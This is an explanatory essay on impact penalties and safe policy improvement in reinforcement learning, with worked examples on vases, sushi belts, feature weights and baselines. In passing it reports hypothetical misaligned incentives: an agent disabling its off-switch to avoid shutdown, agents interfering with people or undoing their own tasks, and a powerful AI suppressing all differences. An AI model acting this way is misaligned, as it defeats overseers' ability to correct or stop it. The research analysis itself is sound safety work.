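# Impact penalties measured against a baseline, and methods for improving a safe policy

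## Side effects and the two ways of limiting them

In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a numerical reward, and an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error to maximize it. A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task does not require and its reward does not account for. The usual example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands on the shortest route. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and breaking the vase does not reduce its reward.

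Researchers have worked on two ways to limit side effects. One is an impact penalty, which reduces the task reward according to how far the agent's effects depart from some baseline, such as the world as it would have been without the agent. The other starts from a policy people already trust and improves it under a guarantee. The two come largely from different fields and protect against different things, which is easy to miss because people call both "safe".

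A more obvious repair is to subtract reward for breaking the vase. This works for the vase, but the same robot could short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that a designer could find and penalise every such disruption. A reward that covers only a small part of a large environment gives no value to the rest, so the agent may do a great deal of damage there for a tiny gain on the task. The list of prohibitions also grows as agents become more capable. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine a designer who adds "and don't kill anyone" to the goal of a powerful system, then has to add clauses about imprisonment, lost happiness and lost liberty because the system can affect those too.

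Amodei and colleagues argued that a general remedy for side effects might carry over from one task to the next, so designers would not have to handle them separately for each task. They reasoned that side effects are similar across very different tasks (knocking over furniture is bad for a painting robot and a cleaning robot alike). They also expected side effects to be harmful on average, since the present state of a place tends to reflect what people want from it. That presumption will fail in some places, but it seems reasonable for an office with a vase in it. But Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has worked on these penalties, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of human values, which would limit how general the remedy can be.

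### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, which here consists of the positions of the robot, the box and the vase, and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is what the robot does in one time step, such as moving one pace forward or to the left. A *policy* is a rule that gives the robot's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Walk straight to the far wall" and "keep to the edge of the room" are both policies. The *reward* is the number the robot receives at each step, here 10 when the box arrives and 0 otherwise.

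The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward *k* steps from now by γ^*k*. The *value function* of a policy gives the total discounted reward the robot can expect from each state if it follows the policy. A *Q-value* gives the expected total if the robot takes a particular action in a state and follows the policy afterwards. The states, actions, rewards and discount factor, together with the *transition probabilities* (the chances of each possible next state after each action), make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in the field.

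Suppose the robot stands at the door, γ is 0.9, and the box arrives in four steps if the robot goes straight ahead through the vase, or in six if it takes the detour. The Q-value of stepping forward is 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56, and the Q-value of stepping aside is 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.31. The vase is part of the state but doesn't affect either value, so the robot breaks it for a gain of 1.25. *Impact Regularization*, a short overview by Turner and Multicore on the Alignment Forum, describes the same problem with an agent that earns time-discounted reward for crossing a room and does best by making a huge mess as it sprints across.

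### The 2016 proposal

Amodei and colleagues sketched five approaches to side effects. The one relevant to both remedies is headed "Define an Impact Regularizer". A regulariser is an extra term that steers an agent away from unwanted solutions. The passage is less than a page long and reports no experiment, but several of its steps have since become separate lines of research. It starts from the idea that designers who dislike side effects can penalise "change to the environment", but such change is hard to define.

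The first attempt, which they call very naive, is to penalise the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the current state $s_i$ and the initial state $s_0$. This penalises the robot for the broken vase, but also for everything else that has changed since it started, whoever changed it. If a colleague comes in and moves a chair, the distance grows, and the robot can reduce the penalty by putting the chair back or avoid it by keeping the colleague out. An agent with this penalty would resist the natural course of events and the actions of other people.

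Their next version compares the future under the agent's current policy with the future under a hypothetical policy $\pi_{null}$ that makes the agent very passive. A robot following $\pi_{null}$ might stand still, for example. The comparison leaves out the chair, which the colleague moves in both futures, but still counts the vase, which breaks only if the robot walks.

Inaction can be a poor baseline when the comparison starts in the middle of a task. If a robot holding a heavy box suddenly stops, the box may fall, and a future with a dropped box is a poor standard of harmlessness. This problem doesn't arise if the comparison starts before the robot has picked up the box. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested replacing inaction with a policy known to have few side effects, even though it does the task less well than it might. For the robot with the box, this might be an old controller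 that moves slowly along the wall. The designer would then try to improve that policy.

They warned that the result for all these versions may depend heavily on how the designer describes the state and measures distance. For example, the description can determine whether a spinning fan counts as a constant part of the room or as something that is always changing.

For the idea of improving a safe policy, they cited four earlier papers and claimed only that their suggestion was "somewhat reminiscent" of them. They were right to be cautious, since none of the four is about side effects. Two come from control engineering and concern reachability, which means the states a system can get to from its current one. In *Controllers for reachability specifications for hybrid systems*, Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry (1999) considered a controller with several goals of unequal importance. They first find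 the least restrictive class of controllers that meets the most important goal, which they call safety, and then look for the most efficient controller in that class. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) gave an algorithm for finding the states from which a system can end up somewhere unsafe whatever its controller does. With two aircraft, "unsafe" means closer than five miles, and the states to avoid extend many miles ahead of a plane but not far behind it.

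This is close to what the 2016 passage describes, a safe region with room for improvement inside it. But someone has to define beforehand what counts as unsafe. The robot avoids breaking the vase if the designer has included "vase broken" among the forbidden states, so the designer again has to list the side effects to avoid.

The other two papers are about planning with unreliable transition probabilities, which engineers usually estimate from past data. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002; journal version 2005) replaced the single estimate with a set of candidates. The planner scores each policy by its lowest expected reward under any candidate, then picks the policy with the highest score. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) showed that for well-chosen sets this takes hardly more computing than ordinary planning.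 In its path-planning example, the robust policy had a much better worst-case expected travel time, even with only a crude guess at the uncertainty. Amodei and colleagues loosely called this work "robust policy improvement", but both papers compute a robust policy from scratch rather than improving a trusted one. Both also take the reward as the designer wrote it, so a robust plan may still break vases if the reward doesn't penalize that.

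Amodei and colleagues credit Armstrong (2012) with a precursor to the penalty half of the proposal. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong asked readers of the forum LessWrong for help with a design in which one AI writes the code of another and sends it down a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The possible erasure defines "the world in which the second AI never existed". The first AI has to maximise a utility function while keeping the difference between that world and the one in which the code arrives small. Armstrong's example was a paperclip maker whose utility stops rising at a thousand clips.

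A commenter objected that such a system might spread nanotechnology across the world to cancel every effect of its existence. This is speculation about a machine far more capable than a robot with a box, but the reasoning is sound. A penalty on every difference rewards the agent for suppressing differences, and suppressing them can take a lot of power.

### Penalty, constraint and budget

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, put the penalty into the general form that makes its parts easy to separate. At each time step *t* the agent receives

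$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows. The baseline state $s'_{t+1}$ is whatever the designer compares it with, for example the starting state or the state that inaction would have produced. The deviation measure *d* turns the difference between the two into a number, and the penalty weight λ sets how much that number matters. (Krakovna and colleagues write β for the weight. Armstrong and Levinstein, who score whole courses of events and not single steps, write $U = u - \mu R$.)

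In the door example, suppose *d* counts the objects that break in a step, λ is 2, and the vase breaks two steps from now. The discounted penalty is 2 × 0.9² = 1.62. Stepping forward is now worth 6.56 − 1.62 = 4.94, less than the detour's 5.31, so the robot takes the detour.

Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with a second case, in which an agent's task is to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but here the task requires it. If the omelette earns 10 and takes three eggs, then with the same λ of 2, and ignoring the discount, cooking brings 10 − 6 = 4 and leaving the eggs alone brings 0, so the agent cooks. The formula has no separate rules for eggs and vases. The outcomes differ because the robot could spare the vase with little loss of reward, while this agent can spare the eggs only by giving up the omelette.

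A hard constraint cannot make this distinction. If the agent must never make its starting state unreachable, it cannot make an omelette, however large the reward. Krakovna and colleagues grant that constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but find them too inflexible as a general guard against side effects.

Amodei and colleagues also mention giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact, but they don't develop the idea. Suppose the budget is three breakages per task. The robot can then make the omelette, but it can also break the vase, because impact within the budget is not penalized and the robot still gains 1.25 by hurrying. The designer could allow three breakages for the omelette and none for the box, but would have to know in advance how much damage each task needs.

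One advantage of a budget over a penalty is that it limits impact however large the reward is. If the reward for delivery rises from 10 to 100, the gain from the short route becomes about 12.5, and a penalty of 1.62 no longer deters the agent from taking it. Armstrong and Levinstein addressed this problem by putting an upper bound on the task utility, at a level the agent can nearly reach without much trouble, while letting the penalty grow without limit. Beyond a certain point, the gain in task utility from more impact cannot offset the penalty.

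### Two meanings of "safe"

Amodei and colleagues proposed starting from a safe policy, meaning one with few side effects. In research on *safe policy improvement*, "safe" instead means that the new policy is, with a stated confidence, no worse than the old one in the given reward, up to a stated tolerance. Amodei and colleagues also come close to this second meaning when they discuss exploration and cite a method for policy updates that are "good with high probability".

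The room with the vase shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the robot's present controller takes the detour, which earns 5.31 in the original reward, before any penalty. Engineers run an improvement method that accepts a new policy only if it is shown to earn at least as much. The straight route earns 6.56, so the method accepts it, and the robot breaks the vase even though the guarantee holds. A robot that stands at the door forever breaks nothing, but it earns 0, so it fails any test that requires it to do at least as well as the old controller.

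Starting from a harmless policy therefore does not ensure that later versions will be harmless. The designer also needs a safeguard that stays in force as the policy changes, such as a penalty for departing from the trusted behaviour or a set of states that the agent may not enter. Amodei and colleagues wrote only that one could "seek to improve the policy from there", and did not specify how to limit side effects as the reward increases.

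## Deciding which changes in the environment count

An impact penalty measures the distance between two states, which depends on what the designer includes in the state. For example, the spinning fan that Amodei and colleagues mention might turn twice a second while a robot reads the room every tenth of a second. If the state includes the angle of one blade, the readings are 0°, 72°, 144°, 216°, 288° and back to 0°. Measured the short way round the circle and divided by 180, the distance from the starting state is 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0 again. It averages 0.48 over a full turn, although nothing in the room has really changed. If the state includes only whether the fan is on, the distance is 0 at every reading.

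The choice also affects what the robot does. If the state includes the blade angle, the robot can remove the penalty by stopping the fan when the blade is at 0°. If it includes only whether the fan is on, stopping the fan adds 1 to the distance, so the robot has a reason to leave it running.

### Weighting the features

A designer who knows the room can describe it with a list of features $f_i$ and give each a weight $w_i$. The distance between the actual state $s$ and the baseline state $s'$ is then

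$$d(s, s') = \sum_i w_i\,|f_i(s) - f_i(s')|$$

In the earlier example, the straight route through the vase was worth 6.56 and the detour 5.31. Suppose the detour now goes through a side door, which the robot opens and leaves open. The designer records whether the vase is intact (1 or 0), whether the door is open (1 or 0), and the robot's distance in metres from its starting point. Both routes end four metres away. To keep the arithmetic short, the robot receives the penalty once, on arrival, with λ = 1 and no discount.

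| Weights: vase, door, position | Straight through the vase | Detour through the door |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0.5, 0.1 | 6.56 − 3 − 0.4 = 3.16 | 5.31 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 4.41 |
| 1, 1, 0.1 | 6.56 − 1 − 0.4 = 5.16 | 5.31 − 1 − 0.4 = 3.91 |
| 3, 0.5, 1.5 | 6.56 − 3 − 6 = −2.44 | 5.31 − 0.5 − 6 = −1.19 |

With the first set of weights the robot spares the vase, and with the second it breaks the vase. The straight route is worth 1.25 more before the penalty, so the penalty weight on the vase must be at least 1.25 higher than the weight on the door. The position term is the same for both routes, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. But in the third row its weight is so large that the robot does best by never leaving its starting point, which scores 0. A change of units can have the same effect, because if the position is recorded in centimetres and the weight stays at 0.1, the four metres add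 40 to the penalty.

### Variables for a whole world

For a much more powerful AI, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed using millions or billions of variables, most of which nobody cares about individually, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hoped that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of these variables.

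Two possible worlds count as the same world if every variable has the same value in both. Armstrong and Levinstein call this coarse-graining. It removes differences that don't matter, such as the exact position of the atoms in a president's body.

As in Armstrong's 2012 proposal, the comparison is with a world in which chance keeps the AI from ever running, here by blocking the signal that switches it on. Call the signal's arrival $X$ and its failure $\neg X$, and let $V_w$ be the list of variable values in world $w$. One version of the penalty is the largest difference in the probability of any cell:

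$$R = \max_w |P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)|$$

Armstrong and Levinstein use probabilities because small causes can have large effects that nobody could foresee. In their example, an AI serves apricots instead of biscuits to a capricious voter, who then swings a very close election. The outcome matters a great deal, but the choice of breakfast should count as low impact because, judged beforehand, it hardly changed the probability of either result.

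Suppose the only variable is whether the Shanghai index closes higher. If the probability is 0.52 without the AI and 0.53 with it, *R* is 0.01. If the AI buys up the market and raises the probability to 0.95, *R* is 0.43.

The formula works less well with more variables. Thirty independent yes-or-no variables with even odds make about a billion cells, each with a probability of about one in a billion. An AI that takes complete control of one variable doubles the probability of half the cells and reduces the rest to zero. No cell changes by more than about one in a billion, so *R* stays close to zero. *R* becomes large only when the AI fixes nearly all the variables at once. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work. Comparing the variables one at a time would avoid this problem.

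The designer also has to leave some variables out. The AI's own electricity consumption would reveal that it was on, but the whole county's consumption can be included if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. If the AI is supposed to send a message, the designer can exclude the message's contents by comparing only worlds in which the same message appears. The penalty then covers the AI's other effects but does not make the message safe.

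One advantage of the scheme is that its variables don't need careful definitions. The "stock exchange" variable can be whatever signal comes down a particular wire, even if the wire carries only noise in some worlds. But the AI must not be able to see the effects of its actions in too much detail, or every action will seem to change something. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a more capable agent may benefit from changing its own description of the world, and the designer would then lose control over the level of detail. They also knew of no working method that used Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities.

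### Asking which features may change

A household robot needs far fewer variables, and it can ask its owner about them. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features into free ones, which the agent may change; locked ones, which it must not change; and unknown ones. The agent treats an unknown feature as locked until the user answers a question about it.

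The planner enforces this with a constraint on $x(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times the agent will take action *a* in state *s*. It maximizes the total reward $\sum x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ while requiring $x(s,a)=0$ in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. The carpet needs no weight, because no reward is large enough to justify dirtying it without permission.

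In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in an office. The shortest path crosses a clean carpet. Other paths require opening a door, and some also require moving a box that might contain something fragile. Asking the user about every object would be tedious, and some objects don't matter. To find the relevant ones, the algorithm first plans as if every unknown feature were free to change and notes which features the plan changes. It then locks combinations of those features and plans again, until no new relevant features appear. In the office, this eliminates one box and one door, because no optimal path would disturb them whatever the user said.

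Suppose the robot may ask one question about two features. In a simplified version of the office, one slow path is known to be safe and is worth 2. Crossing the carpet is worth 10, opening the door is worth 5, and opening the door and moving the box is worth 8. The robot compares each possible question with the one that would have been best to ask in the worst case.

| Features in the question | Worst case for this question | Best question would have earned | This question earns | Regret |
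|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Only door and box are free | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Carpet and box | Only door and box are free | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Door and box | Only the carpet is free | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The robot asks about the carpet and the door because that question has the smallest worst-case regret. This *minimax-regret* rule doesn't require the robot to estimate how likely the user is to say yes.

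Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms, each a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets and at least one safe path to the switch. Their algorithm always found a question as good as the one exhaustive search found, in less time. A simpler method that added features greedily did well when the question covered few features but fell behind as the number grew. When the robot could ask about nearly every carpet, the method of choosing made little difference.

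These were small simulations in which the robot knew exactly what every action would do. Larger problems would require approximations. An approximate search for questions may lead the robot to ask something unhelpful, but the final plan still avoids every feature the user hasn't approved. That safety guarantee depends on the planner that produces the final plan, and an approximate planner may not fully enforce the constraint.

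The method also assumed that the robot already had a safe path. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, deals with a robot that has none. The robot asks questions such as "Can I move box b1 away?" and tries to ask as few as possible, on average, before it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

### Permitting types of change

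Locking a feature forbids changes in both directions, so a robot that is forbidden to dirty a clean carpet is also forbidden to clean a dirty one. Alex Turner's proposal, whitelisting, instead gives the agent a list of permitted changes and penalises all others. The list can include changing a carpet from dirty to clean without including the reverse.

The agent assigns probabilities to what each object might be, and the penalty depends on how those probabilities shift. Suppose the agent gives an object a 90% chance of being a vase and a 10% chance of being a pile of shards, and a collision reverses those figures. A probability of 0.8 has moved from "vase" to "shards". If that change isn't on the whitelist, the agent receives a penalty proportional to 0.8.

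Commenters on the LessWrong post *Worrying about the Vase: Whitelisting* objected mainly that the agent would interfere with other people, since it is penalized for unlisted changes no matter who causes them. One commenter suggested comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Turner thought this wouldn't be enough, because people also react to what the agent does, and those reactions would still count against it.

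His example was an agent that cures the sick. The list may permit "sick to healthy", but healthy people go on to break things they would not have broken if they had died. An agent penalized for those breakages might cure everyone of cancer and then put them in stasis. The case is far-fetched, but a more ordinary agent could face the same problem if its designer remembers to permit the result of a task but forgets what people will do with it.

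### Preserving what others can do

Another option is to list the goals that other people or agents might have, and to plan so that these stay achievable. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) does this for symbolic planning, in which a state is a set of true-or-false facts. The paper gives the example of a robot that still has a screwdriver when it finishes its task, which may suit the robot but leaves everyone else who needs the screwdriver worse off.

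The main example is a truck driving to a factory. It leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter those squares afterwards. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, it blocks all three goals and scores 3. The truck can also clean up to three squares, and a better plan uses this ability to keep the tree and the fountain reachable, which lowers the score to 1. The raccoon still has to take a different path than it had planned, which would count against the truck if the designer wanted to preserve plans as well as goals.

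To find such a plan, Klassen and colleagues add extra steps to the planning problem. Once the truck reaches the factory, the planner stores a copy of the resulting state. For each goal on the list, the planner either finds a way for that animal to achieve it from the stored state, which adds no penalty, or gives the goal up and adds its weight to the total penalty. The solution with the lowest total penalty keeps the greatest total weight of goals achievable. A goal's weight can represent its importance or the probability that someone will pursue it next.

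The experiments also show why counting changes can be misleading. In the truck problem, a planner that minimised the number of changed facts reduced them from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three goals. In one floor-tiling problem, it reduced the changed facts from six to two but blocked a goal that an ordinary planner had left achievable. It did better in a storage problem, where it changed 10 facts instead of 14 and blocked no goals instead of two. The goal-preserving planner blocked one goal in the truck problem and none in the other two, but planning for the truck took 38 seconds instead of half a second.

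Klassen and colleagues consider only what others can do immediately after the plan ends, so their method doesn't cover people working alongside the robot. They also warn that an agent protecting the goals on its list might disrupt goals that aren't on it.

### Comparing software before and after a task

When an agent operates software, a designer has more data to work with because the environment already stores much of its state in databases and files. AppWorld, a test environment that Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, simulates nine everyday applications, including versions of Gmail, Venmo and Amazon. AppWorld has 101 database tables with about 370,000 rows, according to *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small language models to work together. After each task, a program checks the final database against several hand-written assertions that must hold if the agent did the task correctly.

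Suppose a user asks an agent to repay Ana $20. The evaluator copies the database before the task, compares the copy with the database afterwards, and lists every row that differs.

| Difference | How the evaluator classifies it |
|---|---|
| A new $20 payment to Ana | Required |
| The user's balance is $20 lower and Ana's $20 higher | Required |
| The time of the user's last login has changed | Permitted |
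| Two old payment requests have disappeared | Side effect |
| A note containing Ana's address has changed | Side effect |

Side effects are the changed rows that remain after the evaluator removes the required and permitted changes. If the agent records a payment but also deletes two requests and alters a note, an assertion that the payment exists will still pass. To catch the deletions and the altered note, the evaluator must also assert that no other row has changed. It still needs the list of permitted changes, because login times and similar records change whenever anyone uses the system.

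The same method works for files. The evaluator can compute each file's checksum, a short code that depends on the file's contents, and look for checksums that have changed. No one has to predict which file the agent might damage.

A comparison of stored data can miss harm that leaves no trace in it. If the agent reads a private message and passes it to an outsider through a channel that the database doesn't record, every row may look the same. Deleting a file and restoring it later also leaves no difference at the end, even if someone needed the file in between. On a live system, other people may change rows at the same time, and a simple comparison would include their changes with the agent's. A test environment with only one active user avoids that problem.

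### Whether the list already contains human values

All these methods require the designer to specify something about what matters. One objection is that a list good enough to work would already contain the human values it was meant to replace. A commenter on *Worrying about the Vase: Whitelisting* argued similarly that some instructions, such as "make money" or "win this war", unavoidably have many side effects, so an AI needs a detailed model of the user's values to carry them out acceptably. The commenter added that an AI with such a model could also handle simple tasks safely, so it wouldn't need a separate method for avoiding side effects. Turner replied that designers may not know whether the AI has the right values, and that an impact measure, like an off-button, is useful as a backup.

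An impact penalty used as a backup still has to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions yield the same output of the product, but one produces 10 kg of toxic waste and the other 30 kg of oxygen. The controller chooses the toxic reaction because it releases less mass. Raising λ, the weight on the penalty, doesn't help, because it penalizes the oxygen even more and eventually makes the controller shut the plant down. The designer has to give toxic waste a greater weight than oxygen, which requires a judgement about harm.

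The objection is therefore strong against weighted distances. In the vase and door example, the designer had to know how much worse a broken vase is than an open door, in the same units as the task reward. The objection is weaker against Zhang and colleagues' method, because a user can say whether a carpet may get dirty without knowing how many points to deduct for it. The robot doesn't need to learn the user's reasons, and if it wrongly treats a feature as locked, it usually just takes a slower route. Lindner and colleagues suggest that impact penalties could work similarly, with the agent asking the designer for feedback when the penalty is high.

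This partial knowledge may well be enough for a robot in an office or an agent with access to a few applications. It is less likely to be enough when a task requires many changes, or when permission for one change depends on others. For example, an owner might accept an open interior door only while the exterior door is closed. Zhang and colleagues note that such conditions can greatly increase the number of cases the planner must consider. An instruction like "make money" would require the user to answer so many questions that the answers would amount to a detailed account of their values.

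An agent also can't ask about a feature that is missing from its model. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), a robot pushes a box over a rug and dirties the rug because its model doesn't include that effect. The robot has no reason to ask about the rug, so it has to learn from the user's feedback. Relative reachability and attainable utility measure what an agent can still do, so they don't need a list of protected features, but they would also miss the dirt on the rug if the state didn't include it.

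## Choosing what the agent's effects are compared with

Besides a definition of the state, the penalty needs a baseline state $s'_t$ to compare with the actual state $s_t$. Most published work uses one of three baselines. The choice matters little when the robot is alone in a still room, but it becomes important when other things in the room move, or when the robot has already changed something and has to decide what to do next.

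The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began, so $s'_t = s_0$ at every step. The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now had the agent done nothing since the start. A simulator can compute it by starting from $s_0$ and applying the no-op (the action that stands for doing nothing) $t$ times. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now had the agent replaced only its last action with the no-op. For this baseline, the simulator starts from $s_{t-1}$ and applies one no-op.

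Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency* (2019) and interpreted each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. A designer who uses the starting-state baseline assumes that things were already in good order when the agent arrived, while one who uses the inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will put them in order. The stepwise baseline allows for people and processes that keep adjusting to what the agent does.

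Armstrong and Levinstein compare the agent's effects with a world in which the AI never receives its start signal. This is close, but not identical, to the inaction baseline. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent can influence its surroundings just by being there, as when an idle robot blocks a doorway.

### The starting state and interference

Krakovna and colleagues built a small test called Sushi. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action the agent takes, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can reach the goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt.

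A penalty measured against the starting state counts a dish that a person eats as a permanent change. The agent can avoid this penalty by taking the food away from the person. This is *interference*: the agent stops changes it did not cause, because the penalty counts them. Turner and colleagues point out that even the movement of a clock's hands counts as a departure from the starting state.

The agents in this test used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value estimate for every state-action pair. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with random exploration falling to zero over the first 9,000, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds. A performance score hidden from the agent measured how well it did what the designer wanted, scaled so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant interference. For every combination of baseline and deviation measure, Krakovna and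 colleagues tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best, so a score of 0 means that none of those weights helped.

They used three deviation measures: unreachability, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state; relative reachability, the average loss in the ability to reach each possible state; and attainable utility, which tracks how much reward the agent could still earn under other reward functions. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0. With either inaction baseline, all three measures scored close to 1.

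Unreachability also avoided interference when used with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent can't restore the starting state in Sushi whatever it does. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum of 1 and doesn't affect which route the agent takes.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Both routes to the goal are equally long, so even a tiny penalty can determine which one the agent takes. The test therefore shows the direction of the incentive but gives little information about its strength.

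### Inaction from the start and offsetting

The inaction baseline removes this problem, because the person also eats the sushi in the world where the agent does nothing. But it creates a different problem, in which the agent collects the reward for its task and then undoes the result to bring the world back to the baseline. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, called this "overcompensation", and later papers call it *offsetting*.

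In the test for this, called Vase, a vase replaces the sushi on the belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. This time the agent is supposed to take the vase off the belt and then leave it alone.

Suppose the vase will break at step 4 unless the agent lifts it off the belt, which the agent does at the last moment. The episode lasts 20 steps, λ is 1, and the deviation is 0.5 whenever only one of the two worlds contains a whole vase. Under the inaction baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 0.5 at each of steps 4 to 20, for a total of 8.5. It can avoid most of this penalty by immediately putting the vase back at the end of the belt. If the vase is broken by step 6, the two worlds match again, and the agent is penalized only for steps 4 and 5, for a total of 1.

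| Baseline | Rescue the vase and keep it | Rescue it, then let it break by step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 50 − 0 = 50 | 50 − 7.5 = 42.5 |
| Inaction | 50 − 8.5 = 41.5 | 50 − 1 = 49 |
| Stepwise inaction | 50 − 0.5 = 49.5 | 50 − 0.5 = 49.5 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 0.5 once, at step 4, when a no-op would have let the vase fall. At step 5 the comparison starts from a world in which the vase is already safe, so the agent receives no penalty for keeping it intact and can't reduce its total penalty by breaking it.

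Changing the penalty weight λ doesn't fix the inaction baseline. The agent scores 50 − 8.5λ if it keeps the vase and 50 − λ if it breaks it, so for any positive λ it prefers breaking the vase to keeping it. When λ is above 50, the agent prefers not to touch the vase at all.

The experiment mostly supported this. All the penalties with the starting-state and stepwise baselines did well. With the inaction baseline, the measures that count gains as well as losses scored 0, as did the discounted forms of unreachability and relative reachability, which treat a state as less reachable the longer it takes to reach. When discounted attainable utility counted only losses, it avoided offsetting some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to incomplete learning.

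The undiscounted measures that count only losses of reachability passed the test. The agent could always put the vase back on the belt, so lifting it off made no states unreachable and incurred no penalty, which left nothing to offset. These measures avoid offsetting only because they ignore every change the agent could reverse, however slowly. A designer who also wants to penalize reversible changes has to give up the inaction baseline or accept offsetting.

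An agent without any penalty scored 0.98 in Vase. Both tests check for harm that the penalty causes, so passing them shows only that the penalty has not made this agent worse.

### Delayed effects and rollouts

With a one-step comparison, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent lifts the vase at step 2 instead of waiting until the last moment, the vase is whole one step later whether or not the agent acts, so there is no penalty. Delayed damage goes unpenalized too. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still falling and unbroken one step later. By the time it reaches the ground, a no-op can no longer save it, so the vase is broken in the baseline as well.

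The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*, a simulation of what happens if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The designer compares a rollout from the actual state with one from the baseline state. The falling vase breaks in the first rollout and stays on the roof in the second, so the agent incurs the penalty as soon as it lets go of the vase.

Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at a single later step, which is simple but misses whatever happens afterward. Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average over all later steps, with weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ on the comparison $k$ steps ahead. If the vase breaks two steps after the action and the deviation is 0.5 from then on, the penalty with γ = 0.9 is 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405.

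A rollout can make a very large difference to the penalty. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will be permanently shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two time steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step in which the agent is still on. Disabling the switch at step 1 is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at γ = 0.996. They put the value of a no-op at step 1 at $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 249, because they assume the agent will then maximize the auxiliary reward by disabling the switch at step 2. The one-step comparison therefore gives a penalty of 250 − 249 = 1.

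In effect, that comparison is between disabling the switch now and disabling it a moment later. Disabling the switch should instead be compared with the outcome in which the agent never touches it and shuts down, which gives a penalty of 250. A rollout reaches that outcome because the simulated agent keeps doing nothing. In the experiments, the agents with rollouts simulated up to step 9, and the exact length made no difference as long as the relevant events fell within it.

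Rollouts need a model that can predict what happens when the agent does nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect one. Lindner and colleagues object that the agent in a rollout takes one action and then stops, so any action that is safe only because of the agent's later actions will look dangerous. A jump, for example, looks dangerous if the agent does nothing to land safely. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy after the action instead. That seems right for the jump, but it makes the penalty depend on a policy that is still changing during training.

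### When the agent ought to undo its own work

Sometimes the designer wants the agent to offset its effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) gave an example in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent has to go to a shop, and it must open the front door to leave the house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors.

With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent receives a penalty for the vase's predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door behind it. Once the agent is outside, a no-op would lead to an open door and a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no penalty, while closing it takes an extra step. If the deviation measure counts changes in both directions, the agent is even penalized again for saving the vase. The inaction baseline compares the world with one in which the agent never left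 the house and the vase is whole, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

Krakovna described a more alarming case in a forum post that Flo summarized for the Alignment Newsletter. A car has to reach the end of a straight road. It accelerates once and then keeps its speed by default. Further along, the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing. The rollout penalizes the agent when it accelerates, because doing nothing afterwards means hitting the pedestrian. After that, the baseline includes the collision, so driving on adds no penalty and braking would probably add one.

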